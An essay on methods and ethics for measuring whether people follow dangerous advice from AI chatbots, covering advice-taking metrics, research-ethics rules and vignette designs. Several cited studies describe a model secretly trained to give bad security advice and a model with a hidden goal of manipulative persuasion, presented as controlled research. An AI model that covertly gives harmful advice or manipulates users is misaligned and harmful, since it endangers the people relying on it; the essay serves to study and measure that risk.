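# Ethically measuring whether people would follow dangerous advice from AI

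## What it means to follow dangerous advice, and how following is measured

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about medicines, food, money and work, and acting on some of the answers would hurt them. Doctors have described a man who developed bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. One case shows that people can follow such advice, but not what share of those who receive a dangerous answer follow it. Anyone judging how much harm a faulty system will do needs to know that share.

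A direct experiment could measure whether people follow dangerous advice. Researchers would recruit 2,000 people who want to know how much of a medicine to take, randomly give half of them the correct dose and the other half a harmful one, and count how many people in each half took the harmful dose. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the halves would be the effect of the advice. Nobody can ethically run this experiment, because it produces a result only if some participants poison themselves. The danger would far exceed minimal risk, the level of risk in ordinary life that research rules use as a threshold. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) rule out real harm to participants as indefensible, and other researchers on the subject work under the same limit. They therefore use substitutes, such as replacing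 the harmful dose with a harmless one or asking participants about the act instead of having them do it. Whether a substitute still gives a valid answer depends on exactly what the researchers want to measure.

### Dangerous advice

Dangerous advice is advice that would probably cause serious harm to the person or to others if someone acted on it, whether or not the person can recognize the danger. For example, if a chatbot tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, following the advice is likely to seriously harm the child, and the answer may contain no sign of the error.

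A chatbot wrongly calling a mushroom edible is nearly as clear an example, though it shows why the word "probably" matters. Someone who eats a small piece of a deadly species and survives has still acted on dangerous advice, because the definition is based on what was likely beforehand, regardless of luck.

The screen lock is a harder case, and it comes from a real experiment. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals to set up a laptop for an imaginary job at home. A chatbot helped them with five security tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, which recommended turning the screen lock off or choosing the longest possible delay. Following that advice will probably do no harm if the user lives alone, but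 it might if the laptop is full of customers' names and addresses and left open in a shared flat. The case is therefore borderline under the definition, and its results apply to poisonings only by analogy.

Advice to leave a job usually doesn't count as dangerous. It may be poor advice, but it threatens no serious harm to someone with savings and other offers. It could be ruinous for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that life choices have no clear benchmark for a correct answer and that the consequences may take days or weeks to appear. A researcher who wants to use such a case has to decide in advance for whom resigning would be dangerous.

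### Following

A person follows advice when they do what it says because the adviser gave it.

The first requirement is to measure following separately from belief. A person can accept that the mushroom is edible and still leave it on the plate because they dislike mushrooms. Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and behaviour in 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to a Google model with a hidden goal of persuading them or read cards that argued for one side. They then had the chance to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. On the health questions, the model changed more people's minds than the cards did when it was told to use manipulative tactics, but neither of the two measures of behaviour differed significantly between the groups. The cards were unusually persuasive on health, so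 the comparison may understate the model's effect there. On public policy and on finance, one measure of behaviour changed and the other did not. A researcher who had recorded only beliefs would have reported an effect in all three areas and missed that the effect on behaviour was less consistent.

Liking advice is different from acting on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that separates bystanders, who rate advice without using it, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it.

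Trust is an attitude, and people can follow an adviser they distrust. In the screen-lock case, five of the six people who got the bad advice distrusted the chatbot on that task. Over all the tasks with bad advice, Lit and colleagues recorded distrust 17 times and trust 11 times, yet eight of the 15 participants carried out all the bad advice they received and four more carried out some of it. One of them, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". (The paper also gives a count by task, 16 of 30, which is lower than those figures imply; even in a small study the level depends on how one scores it.)

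That experiment also shows how easily advice can become an order. An order comes from someone who is entitled to demand the act or able to punish a refusal, whereas advice leaves the decision with the person. The researchers instructed participants, on a task sheet, to set the screen lock based on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access to check it. "I trust it because I was told to use it," one wrote. Some participants who seemed to follow the advice may have been obeying the researchers.

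Persuasion is something a speaker does, while following is something the listener does. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. People can follow advice without any persuasion. For example, a chatbot can state a wrong dose in one sentence, with no argument, and a reader may take it.

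The requirement of a cause is the more troublesome one to measure. A person who has picked a basket of mushrooms may have meant to eat them anyway. If the chatbot then calls them edible and the person eats them, the act agrees with the advice, but nobody can tell from the act alone whether the advice produced it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) puts this into a simple model of a court judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation. With probability *J* the judge follows it, and otherwise decides as if it were not there. If the judge's own decision would have matched the recommendation with probability *q*, then

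share of decisions that match = *J* + (1 − *J*) × *q*

so the matching share can never be lower than the following share and is usually higher. With *J* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5, 70% of decisions match. But 70% also match if the judge never glances at the recommendation and happens to agree with it 70% of the time.

The choice of measure can affect how often people appear to follow advice. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in the courts, cites a finding that judges followed the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool 70% of the time, and an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The people and tasks differed, but so did the measure. The first figure counts every decision that matched the advice, including those the judges would have made anyway, while the second counts only predictions that changed.

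### The judge-adviser experiment and the weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard way to separate following from agreement, which they call the judge-adviser experiment. The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision; the "adviser" is another person or a machine. It runs in three steps:

1. The participant sees a question and commits to a first answer.
2. The participant sees the adviser's answer to the same question.
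3. The participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one.

The first answer stands in for what the person would have done without advice, so any change towards the advice counts as following. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and in 20 of them people answered before and after seeing the advice.

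Most such experiments ask for numbers. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), typical questions concern the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities, and researchers find these convenient because they can measure the use of advice on a continuous scale. The measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

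Suppose a participant guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the adviser says 900 km, and the participant settles on 600 km. The weight of advice is (600 − 400) / (900 − 400) = 0.4, meaning the participant moved 40% of the way to the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it fully.

The formula gives no value when the first answer equals the advice, and when the two are close, a trivial change produces a large weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore also reports a pooled regression estimate, in which rounds with a wide gap count for more. People sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative. Researchers commonly set negative weights to zero, which raises the average.

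The mean weight of advice is 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42) in the most recent meta-analysis to give an average, which covers 129 samples and 17,296 participants. People therefore give their own guess more weight than the adviser's, although weighting the two equally would usually be more accurate if both guesses were equally good. The average is 0.48 when participants believe the advice is of high quality and 0.32 when they believe it is poor.

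Himmelstein (2022) re-analysed several advice experiments and found in each that people fell into three groups by the weight they gave the advice: those who declined it, those who adopted it and those who compromised. Across more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments, compromise is the most common response, but the mix varies a great deal, and in some experiments more people decline than compromise. We therefore can't conclude from the 39% figure that 39% of people would follow a chatbot's dangerous advice, or that each person would follow it 39% of the way.

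Two groups can give advice the same average weight but differ in how many people take a dangerous dose. Suppose a made-up medicine is harmful above 600 mg, and a chatbot recommends 700 mg to people who each first thought of taking 200 mg. If everyone moves 40% of the way toward the chatbot's figure, they all take 400 mg and nobody is harmed. If 40% of them take the full 700 mg and the rest ignore the advice, the average weight is still 0.4, but two in five people are poisoned.

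Many dangerous acts are yes-or-no choices. A person eats the mushroom or leaves it, and the lock is on or off. If "leave it" is 0 and "eat it" is 1, the formula can return only 0 or 1 for a person whose first answer is 0. Its average over many such people is the share who changed their answer, so for yes-or-no acts one can just count that share.

### The switch rate, and following when the advice is wrong

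That count is the switch rate, which is how often people change to the advised answer when their first answer differed from it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a second opinion that was supposedly from ChatGPT but really from people who had done the task before. The second opinion contradicted their answer on 38.6% of trials, and they switched on 58.3% of those.

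When people get advice from several AIs at once, the switch rate depends heavily on whether the AIs agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports rates of 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the task, when they agreed, and 0.21 to 0.30 in one of the conditions where they were divided.

A switch rate counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, the headline switch rate was 58.3%, but participants were correct 62.7% of the time before the advice and 63.1% after it. With only two possible answers, every switch either corrects a wrong answer or abandons a right one. Since accuracy hardly changed, close to half of the switches must have been away from a right answer.

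For dangerous advice, researchers need to measure how often people follow wrong advice. When a person's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, this rate is the share of cases in which they switch to the wrong answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. In a two-option task, the rate of following wrong advice is one minus relative self-reliance.

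Older practice was looser. In the "traditional view", as Raees and Papangelis call it, any final answer that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. With a deadly mushroom that a chatbot calls edible, the possibilities are these:

| First choice | Final choice | Traditional view | Did the person follow the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Eat it | Over-reliance | Yes |
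| Leave it | Leave it | Appropriate reliance | No |
| Eat it | Eat it | Over-reliance | Cannot tell |
| Eat it | Leave it | Appropriate reliance | No |

The third row describes the person with the basket. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. The advice may have removed a last doubt, but the record would not show it.

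The rate of following wrong advice must be reported separately from the rate of following correct advice, because a combined rate can hide large differences in how often people follow wrong advice. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI helper that was wrong on 8 of 40 questions about strangers' incomes. A participant who always followed the helper would have a compliance rate of 100%, and one who rejected only the eight wrong answers would have a rate of 80%. These rates differ by only 20 points, even though the first participant followed all of the wrong advice and the second followed none of it. If the helper were wrong once in a thousand answers, the difference would be only 0.1 points. Behzad and colleagues therefore report compliance separately for right and wrong predictions.

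If researchers measured only how often people follow wrong advice, a warning that made people reject everything a chatbot tells them would look like a success, even though they would also reject correct doses. Researchers should therefore report how often people follow correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

Readers have to check what each rate is a share of. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and missed 3.9% of the chances to be helped. The 1.7% is not directly comparable with the switch rates above, because it is a share of all the cases where the team began with a right answer, which would include those where the AI was right too. The less often an AI errs, the lower such a figure will be, however readily people follow the errors. When two AI systems agreed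 on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%.

Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice can distort the results. Someone who has just said they would not eat a mushroom may hesitate to change their answer, and someone who expects advice may give the first question little thought. The main alternative, which Behzad and colleagues used, is a control group that does the task without AI. Comparing the groups shows the effect of the advice, but not which individuals followed it. Ibrahim and colleagues object more broadly that people use chatbots in long exchanges, where their own answer is not clearly separate from the chatbot's, and that influence can build up over many turns before there is any decision to record.

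### Predictive validity, level and effect

All these measures come from studies, but the goal is to measure real-life following, which means following advice when the consequences are the person's own. A study's predictive validity is how closely its results match what the same kind of people later do in real life.

A study can match in one respect and fail in another. The level is the share of people who follow the advice. The effect is the difference in that share between two conditions, for instance with and without a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two studies try to predict how people respond to a chatbot's harmful dose:

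| | Follow the plain answer | Follow the answer with a warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Study A | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Study B | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

Study A greatly overestimates how many people follow the advice. If 10,000 people received the plain answer, it would predict 4,000 poisonings when only 1,200 would occur. But a developer could still use it to decide correctly whether to add the warning and to predict how many percentage points following would fall. Study B would be useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients to expect, but it would lead a developer to drop a warning that halves the harm. Study A's estimate of the warning's effect is correct in percentage points but not in proportion, since the warning reduces following by 15% in the study and by 50% in real life.

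The share of people who follow advice in an experiment may not hold in other settings. In the experiments above, the share who changed their answers runs from 7% to 88%, depending on the task, the advisers and the method of counting, and no wrong answer put a participant in danger. Results also differ between populations. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in Britain and the United States and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay participants or paid online workers, and many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise or interests. A difference between two experimental conditions is more likely to hold elsewhere, because anything that inflates following by the same amount in both conditions cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the lack of danger changes how people react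 to a warning, as it might if participants skip warnings about a harm they know cannot reach them.

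## When it is acceptable to expose participants to dangerous advice

The argument against the direct experiment, in which half of the participants would receive a harmful dose, has three premises:

1. Giving people advice that would injure them if they followed it puts them at risk.
2. Researchers may put people at more than minimal risk only for a proportionate benefit and with their informed consent.
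3. People who know that the advice is dangerous won't treat it as they would if they didn't know.

If all three premises hold, researchers cannot tell participants enough to make the experiment ethical without eliminating the behaviour they want to measure. Most substitute designs avoid this problem by making the first premise false. For example, participants may only pick a dose on a screen, so a wrong answer cannot poison anyone.

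### The rules on risk and consent

The second premise comes from the rules that govern research. In the United States, these go back to the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to, which is why researchers need informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and securing as much benefit as possible, so researchers have to weigh risks against benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which limits whom researchers may recruit.

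The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. An ethics board must approve most such studies. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines minimal risk as expected harm or discomfort that is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily experience in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

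A review board can approve a study that exceeds minimal risk if it finds that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. However, the general provision for waiving or altering informed consent applies only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers can therefore withhold some facts in a study with little risk, but in a riskier study they have to tell participants about the risks.

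The Common Rule has an exemption for the mildest studies, those that use "benign behavioral interventions". Participants must be adults who agree in advance. The procedure must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do lasting harm, and researchers must have no reason to expect it to offend or embarrass participants. The rule also sets conditions on how researchers handle identities and sensitive answers. Its examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under noisy conditions. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, wrote in *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017) that the exemption is for research in which a board's review would add little protection. An experiment in which people guess the distance between two cities and then see a chatbot's estimate would probably qualify, though if the researchers mislead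 participants about its purpose, participants must have agreed beforehand that they might be misled. An experiment that sends people home with a harmful dose could not qualify, even if the conversation were short.

Medical researchers in many countries also use the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, revised October 2024) as a guide. Under the declaration, researchers may study people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them, and the search for knowledge must never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. The second rule matters most for the direct experiment, because it means valuable knowledge can't justify tricking people into taking a poison.

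### Do the premises hold?

An adult who hears advice still decides whether to act on it, so one could object to the first premise by arguing that participants who take the harmful dose put themselves at risk. This objection is fairly convincing when the participant can see the danger, for instance if a chatbot advises someone to drive home after six beers. It fails for a wrong dose, because only the researcher knows the dose is wrong. The Belmont Report treats withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgment, without a compelling reason, as a lack of respect for that person.

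The objection that very few people might take the dose is harder to answer. Ethics boards do tend to focus on how bad a harm would be and neglect how unlikely it is. The National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) describes boards that worry about an "eggshell participant", treating the risk to the most fragile person imaginable as the risk to everyone. But in the direct experiment, the researchers don't know the probability that someone will take the dose, because that is what they are trying to measure. A precise estimate would also require many poisonings. When few people follow the advice, the standard error as a fraction of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number who follow it, so getting it down to 10% would require about 100 people to swallow the harmful dose. If almost nobody takes it,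 the experiment is fairly safe but gives only a rough estimate.

Drug trials also expose people to serious risks, but they are compatible with the second premise because patients learn the main risks first and the researchers don't know which treatment will turn out better. *Draft Guidance on Disclosing Reasonably Foreseeable Risks in Research*, issued in 2014 by OHRP, the HHS office that oversees the rules, bases the ethical case for comparing accepted treatments on real uncertainty about the outcome. In the direct experiment, the researchers already know that one of the doses is harmful, and nobody who receives it can benefit.

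The third premise, about behaviour, is only partly true. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which researchers told all 2,302 participants to treat a chatbot's advice with caution. Most participants still reported weeks later that they had followed some of it. Researchers can therefore give a general warning and still have plenty of behaviour to measure, although the trial had no group without the warning and so can't show how much the warning reduced advice-following. But a general warning is not enough for informed consent when the advice could poison someone. Researchers must describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, and in OHRP's view these generally include any risk that the study sets out to measure. They would have to tell participants that the chatbot may recommend a dose that could damage their liver,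 and few people who knew that would take the dose without checking it.

The Belmont Report allows researchers to hide part of a study under three conditions: the hiding is truly necessary, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. The direct experiment might meet the first and last conditions, but its hidden risk is far more than minimal.

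### "People already get this advice from chatbots"

Chatbots already give some people dangerous answers, so the risk a study adds by doing the same depends on how many participants would have received such an answer anyway. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and a filter removed harmful answers before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful answer. At that rate, about ten of the 1,000 people in the harmful half of the direct experiment would have received one anyway, and the researchers would be giving one to the other 990. The rate will differ for other models and questions, but it would have to be close to 100% for the experiment to add almost no risk.

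The argument is much better when researchers only observe. OHRP draws this line in draft, nonbinding guidance on studies of accepted medical treatments. If researchers assign patients to treatments, any risks that differ from those the patients would otherwise have faced count as risks of the research. If patients and their doctors choose the treatments and researchers record what happens, the only risks of the research come from collecting and analysing the data. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Researchers create a risk that someone will take a wrong dose if they insert it into a chatbot's answers, but not if they only read old conversations in which the chatbot gave one.

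Researchers who only observe people already exposed to a danger can still have a duty to intervene. In the Tuskegee study, researchers in the United States followed Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed untreated. They didn't cause the disease, but they kept the men from effective treatment long after it became generally available, so as not to interrupt the study. If existing exposure were a complete excuse, it would excuse much of what they did. A researcher who watches a live conversation and sees someone about to take a harmful dose should warn them, even though this spoils the observation.

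Another version of the argument relies on the definition of minimal risk. If dangerous chatbot answers are now part of daily life, a study that contains one may pose no more than the risks of daily life. The regulations don't specify whose daily life counts. In 1981 HHS referred to the lives of the people in the study, but it left those words out of the definition, and they are still missing from the 2018 text. The National Research Council reports that a consensus has since formed against using participants' own lives as the standard, because researchers could then expose people to greater risks merely because their lives were already dangerous. By that standard, a person who can't afford a doctor and asks a chatbot about every symptom would be a more acceptable subject for a study of wrong doses than a person with good insurance. The council recommended using the general population instead,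 meaning healthy people who live in safe environments. Even if most of them used chatbots, a study that was nearly certain to show them a wrong dose would be far riskier than daily life, where they might see one occasionally.

### "If nobody studies it, the public bears the risk"

If nobody runs the experiment, people outside it will still receive wrong doses, and developers won't know how many take them. Protecting 2,000 participants could then leave many more users in danger, and those users never gave informed consent either. Wagner (2021) makes a similar argument in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* about robots that lead people out of buildings in an emergency. People behave differently when frightened, so designers who rely on unrealistic experiments could increase the danger to real evacuees. The Belmont commission also recognised that avoiding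 harm requires learning what is harmful, and that learning this may expose people to risk.

People may also judge experiments more harshly than untested products. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) summarises an article Meyer wrote with Christopher Chabris about this tendency. Many people object when a company gives some users version A and others version B to learn which is better, but accept the company giving everyone version A without a test. A developer that releases a chatbot without a medical warning has also made a choice for every user, possibly with no evidence.

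This is a good argument for comparing two versions that a developer could reasonably release, such as a chatbot with a short warning and the same chatbot with a long one. It doesn't justify inserting a dose known to be wrong, because no developer could reasonably release that version.

The direct experiment also has less benefit than it seems to, because safer studies can provide some of the same information. A harmless experiment may estimate a warning's effect well enough for a developer to decide whether to add the warning. Developers can also try to reduce the number of dangerous answers without knowing how many people follow them, though this isn't always easy. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear drop in harmful answers when they instructed the model to emphasise safety, although their filter did catch such answers.

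The Belmont Report allows that benefits to society can sometimes justify risks to participants, but only if researchers protect the participants' rights. Deceiving people about a poison violates those rights, even if the experiment would poison 50 participants and the results would save 5,000 users. Someone who counts only the total number of injuries may still think researchers should run it. The report cites the physiologist Claude Bernard for the opposite view, that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others.

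The objection does show that excessive caution harms people. The National Research Council found that boards sometimes demand changes that remove remote risks but can ruin a study's validity. A board that refuses to let adults see a wrong dose in an imaginary case, because one of them might remember and use it, may protect very few people and leave developers with worse information. Wagner wants experiments with real robots operating as they would in an emergency, which makes a study more realistic without requiring a real fire.

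### Who falls outside the rules

A company's self-funded test of its chatbot on its own users usually falls outside the Common Rule, because no federal agency conducts, funds or regulates the test as research. The test may not count as research at all, since the rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* explains that a company's work to check or improve the quality of its products is outside that definition. A developer could therefore remove a medical warning for a million randomly chosen users without asking an ethics board or showing anyone a consent form, and companies' experiments on users rarely go through ethics review. Other laws still apply, including those on negligence. The first premise also applies to users as much as to participants, so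 the lack of a legal duty to seek consent doesn't make a dangerous test acceptable. Critics use the term "IRB laundering" for academics who avoid their own institutional review boards (IRBs) by working with a company.

Some activities are outside the rule for better reasons. Tracking injuries from consumer products does not count as research when a public health authority does it, so an agency could count poisonings that followed chatbot advice. Journalists may investigate individual cases. Foreign researchers without a link to a US agency follow their own countries' rules. For example, Luettgau and most of his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their trial was approved under a British civil service framework and followed the Declaration of Helsinki.

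### People in crisis, minors and the seriously ill

Studies of dangerous advice rarely include the people it could hurt most, although the rules don't ban them from taking part. Under the Common Rule, review boards must take particular care with people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and people with impaired decision-making, and researchers must add safeguards for them. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to justify involving a vulnerable group and to recruit adults before children.

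In practice, researchers find it simpler to leave out people in crisis, minors and people who are seriously ill. A person in crisis might act on advice about self-harm before anyone could step in. Minors generally need a parent's permission, and the exemption for benign interventions covers only adults. A dose that a healthy adult would survive could kill someone with failing kidneys. Researchers do approach seriously ill people for milder studies. SACHRP's *Understanding Minimal Risk* gives the example of an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions with people recruited at a cancer centre, but such an interview doesn't give patients a wrong dose to act on.

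Luettgau and colleagues recruited adults from the general population for a single short conversation, partly for safety. They also did not vary the seriousness of people's problems or the stakes of the advice, and they call doing so "ethically very challenging". They warn that their findings are very difficult to extend to more vulnerable people who use chatbots over long periods.

The size of the resulting error depends on who receives the dangerous answers. If *v* is the share of dangerous answers that go to the kinds of people a study excludes, then

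real level = (1 − *v*) × level among people like the participants + *v* × level among excluded people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people like the participants follow a dangerous answer and 40% of people in crisis do. If people in crisis receive 5% of the dangerous answers, the overall rate is 11.5%, close to the 10% that a study without them would find. If they ask riskier questions and receive half of the dangerous answers, the overall rate is 25%, two and a half times the study's result. A study could also overestimate the rate by excluding seriously ill people, who may check advice with a doctor they see every week. In the British trial, younger adults were more likely to follow advice, but extending that trend to 15-year-olds would be a guess.

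Excluding vulnerable people from research to protect them can also harm them. Under the World Medical Association's 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must weigh that harm against the harm of including them. In studies of dangerous advice, this is a reason to include vulnerable people in the safest designs, such as analyses of past conversations, and to keep them out of any study in which they could act on a wrong answer.

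### Safeguards and their side effects

Safeguards make some studies acceptable that otherwise would not be, but they can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

Screening removes people for whom the advice would be especially dangerous. Researchers might ask about depression, kidney disease or current medicines and turn away anyone who reports them. This changes who is in the sample, with the consequences described above. The questions can also make the remaining participants more cautious. Someone who has just answered ten questions about kidney disease may check a dose more carefully than they would at home.

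Warnings probably make participants less likely to follow the advice. They also make it harder to estimate the effect of a warning, because a comparison group told to "treat this advice with caution" has already been warned. The problem is smaller if the real product carries a similar notice and people pay it the same attention.

Filtering out dangerous advice before participants see it protects them most directly, but researchers then learn only how people respond to advice that passed the filter. People may follow that advice because it is sensible, and might have rejected a harmful answer. A filter can also miss dangerous answers, so researchers still need a plan for the ones that get through.

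With a stopping point, the researcher ends the trial after the participant has committed to an act but before it can do harm, as the psychologist Jerry Burger did in his partial repeat of Milgram's obedience experiments. For example, a participant might measure out a dose of what they believe is medicine, and the researcher would take the cup away before they drink it. The study would then overestimate how often people follow dangerous advice, because some people who measure out a dose would have changed their minds before drinking it, and participants who suspect that a researcher will step in may take risks they wouldn't take alone.

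Calling participants after the study lets researchers find harm and correct false beliefs. This works best for harms that develop slowly, since a call two weeks later cannot help someone who took a poisonous dose on the first evening. Participants who expect the call may carry out advice they would otherwise have forgotten, or may say they followed it because they think the researchers hope to hear that. Calling early to correct the advice protects participants better, but researchers then can't find out who would have followed it the next day.

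## Vignettes: asking what people would do in a described situation

The safest alternative to giving people dangerous advice is to describe it to them. In a vignette study, participants read a short story in which someone receives advice, then say what they would do or what the character should do. Participants aren't asked to act on the advice, so it can be lethal in the story while the study stays within minimal risk. The study takes a few minutes, and participants usually know that the story is invented.

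The drawback of vignettes is that people's predictions about behaviour may be wrong. Social scientists developed vignettes to measure attitudes and moral judgements, but now often use them to forecast what people will do. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 vignette experiments, 45% of which aimed to approximate real behaviour.

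### How researchers build a vignette study

The researcher writes a story with blanks for factors such as who gives the advice, how much harm it would do or how plausible it sounds. A computer fills the blanks at random for each participant, so the source of the advice explains any difference beyond chance between the answers of people who read about a nurse and people who read about a chatbot.

Here is a made-up story with two sources and two levels of danger:

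> Your back has hurt since this morning, and you have already taken four tablets of a painkiller called Solvane, the most the packet allows in a day. You ask [a nurse on a telephone helpline / a health chatbot] what to do. The answer is to take [one more tablet / eight more tablets] now. Would you take the advice?

Suppose 400 people take part, 100 for each version, and these shares say yes:

| | One more tablet | Eight more tablets |
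|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60% | 30% |
| Chatbot | 50% | 10% |

The share is 10 points higher for the nurse than for the chatbot with one tablet and 20 points higher with eight, so the average effect of the source is 15 points. Raising the dose from one tablet to eight lowers the share by 30 points for the nurse and 40 for the chatbot, an average effect of 35 points.

The source matters 10 points more at the higher dose. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it would suggest that people become choosier about their adviser as the danger rises. Interactions are hard to estimate because they combine the random error of all four cells. The standard error here is √[(0.6×0.4 + 0.3×0.7 + 0.5×0.5 + 0.1×0.9)/100], or about 9 points, so a 10-point interaction could easily be chance. The researchers would need about 300 people per cell for the 95% confidence interval around a 10-point interaction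 to exclude zero.

A third factor, such as whether the adviser gives a plausible reason, would double the number of versions to eight. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, describe a Hungarian study that asked people whether they would give researchers their social media data. The study varied five features of the hypothetical project, which made 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 versions. That was too many for one person to read, so the versions were split into 16 sets of 12, and each of 1,000 respondents got one set.

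Whose behaviour participants think about depends on the wording. In a first-person vignette, they imagine themselves in the situation, which is usually described using "you". In a third-person vignette, they read about a character. If asked "Should Maria take the advice?", participants are likely to judge the advice, but someone who thinks Maria should go to hospital might well stay at home in her place.

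The format of the outcome question also matters. A yes-or-no question gives a level, meaning the share of people who say they would follow the advice. A rating from 1 to 5 gives an average, and an average of 3 could mean that everyone is undecided or that half would certainly follow the advice and half certainly wouldn't. Ratings can still show an effect, but they can't be converted into a number of poisonings.

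Researchers also have to decide how much of the danger to reveal. The Solvane story mentions the packet limit, so every participant who reads the story carefully knows that the advice exceeds the limit. But at home, many people with a sore back never look at the packet.

### What vignettes have found about AI health advice

In an early study, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Timothy Bickmore and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to take to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and asked what they would do with the answers. Participants completed 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of the 168, the action they reported could have caused harm, including 27 in which it could have caused death. These counts include harmful decisions from any cause, such as a badly worded question, so they don't measure how often people would follow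 dangerous advice.

Later studies used answers from language models. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer real patients' questions from an online health service. Four doctors judged the accuracy of the AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten questions with an answer from either a doctor or the model, without knowing which. They imagined being the patient and rated their tendency to follow the advice on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.68 for the doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, and the differences were not statistically significant.

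This outcome is an intention, and participants reported about as strong an intention to follow the inaccurate answers as the accurate ones. That is worrying, but it does not show that people would follow dangerous advice. Even an answer that three doctors marked "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked "yes" counted as inaccurate. The questions also ranged from how a football player should tape his fingers to whether medical marijuana interacts with heart medicines. The average therefore mostly reflects how people respond to doubtful advice, some of it about trivial matters.

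*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment much like the Solvane example. The researchers told 1,502 American adults that a fictional patient had received advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant read a low-risk story about eating eggs with high cholesterol and a high-risk story about chest discomfort. In both stories, the researchers also varied whether the advice was intuitive. In the chest story, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Another story, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, tested political slant.

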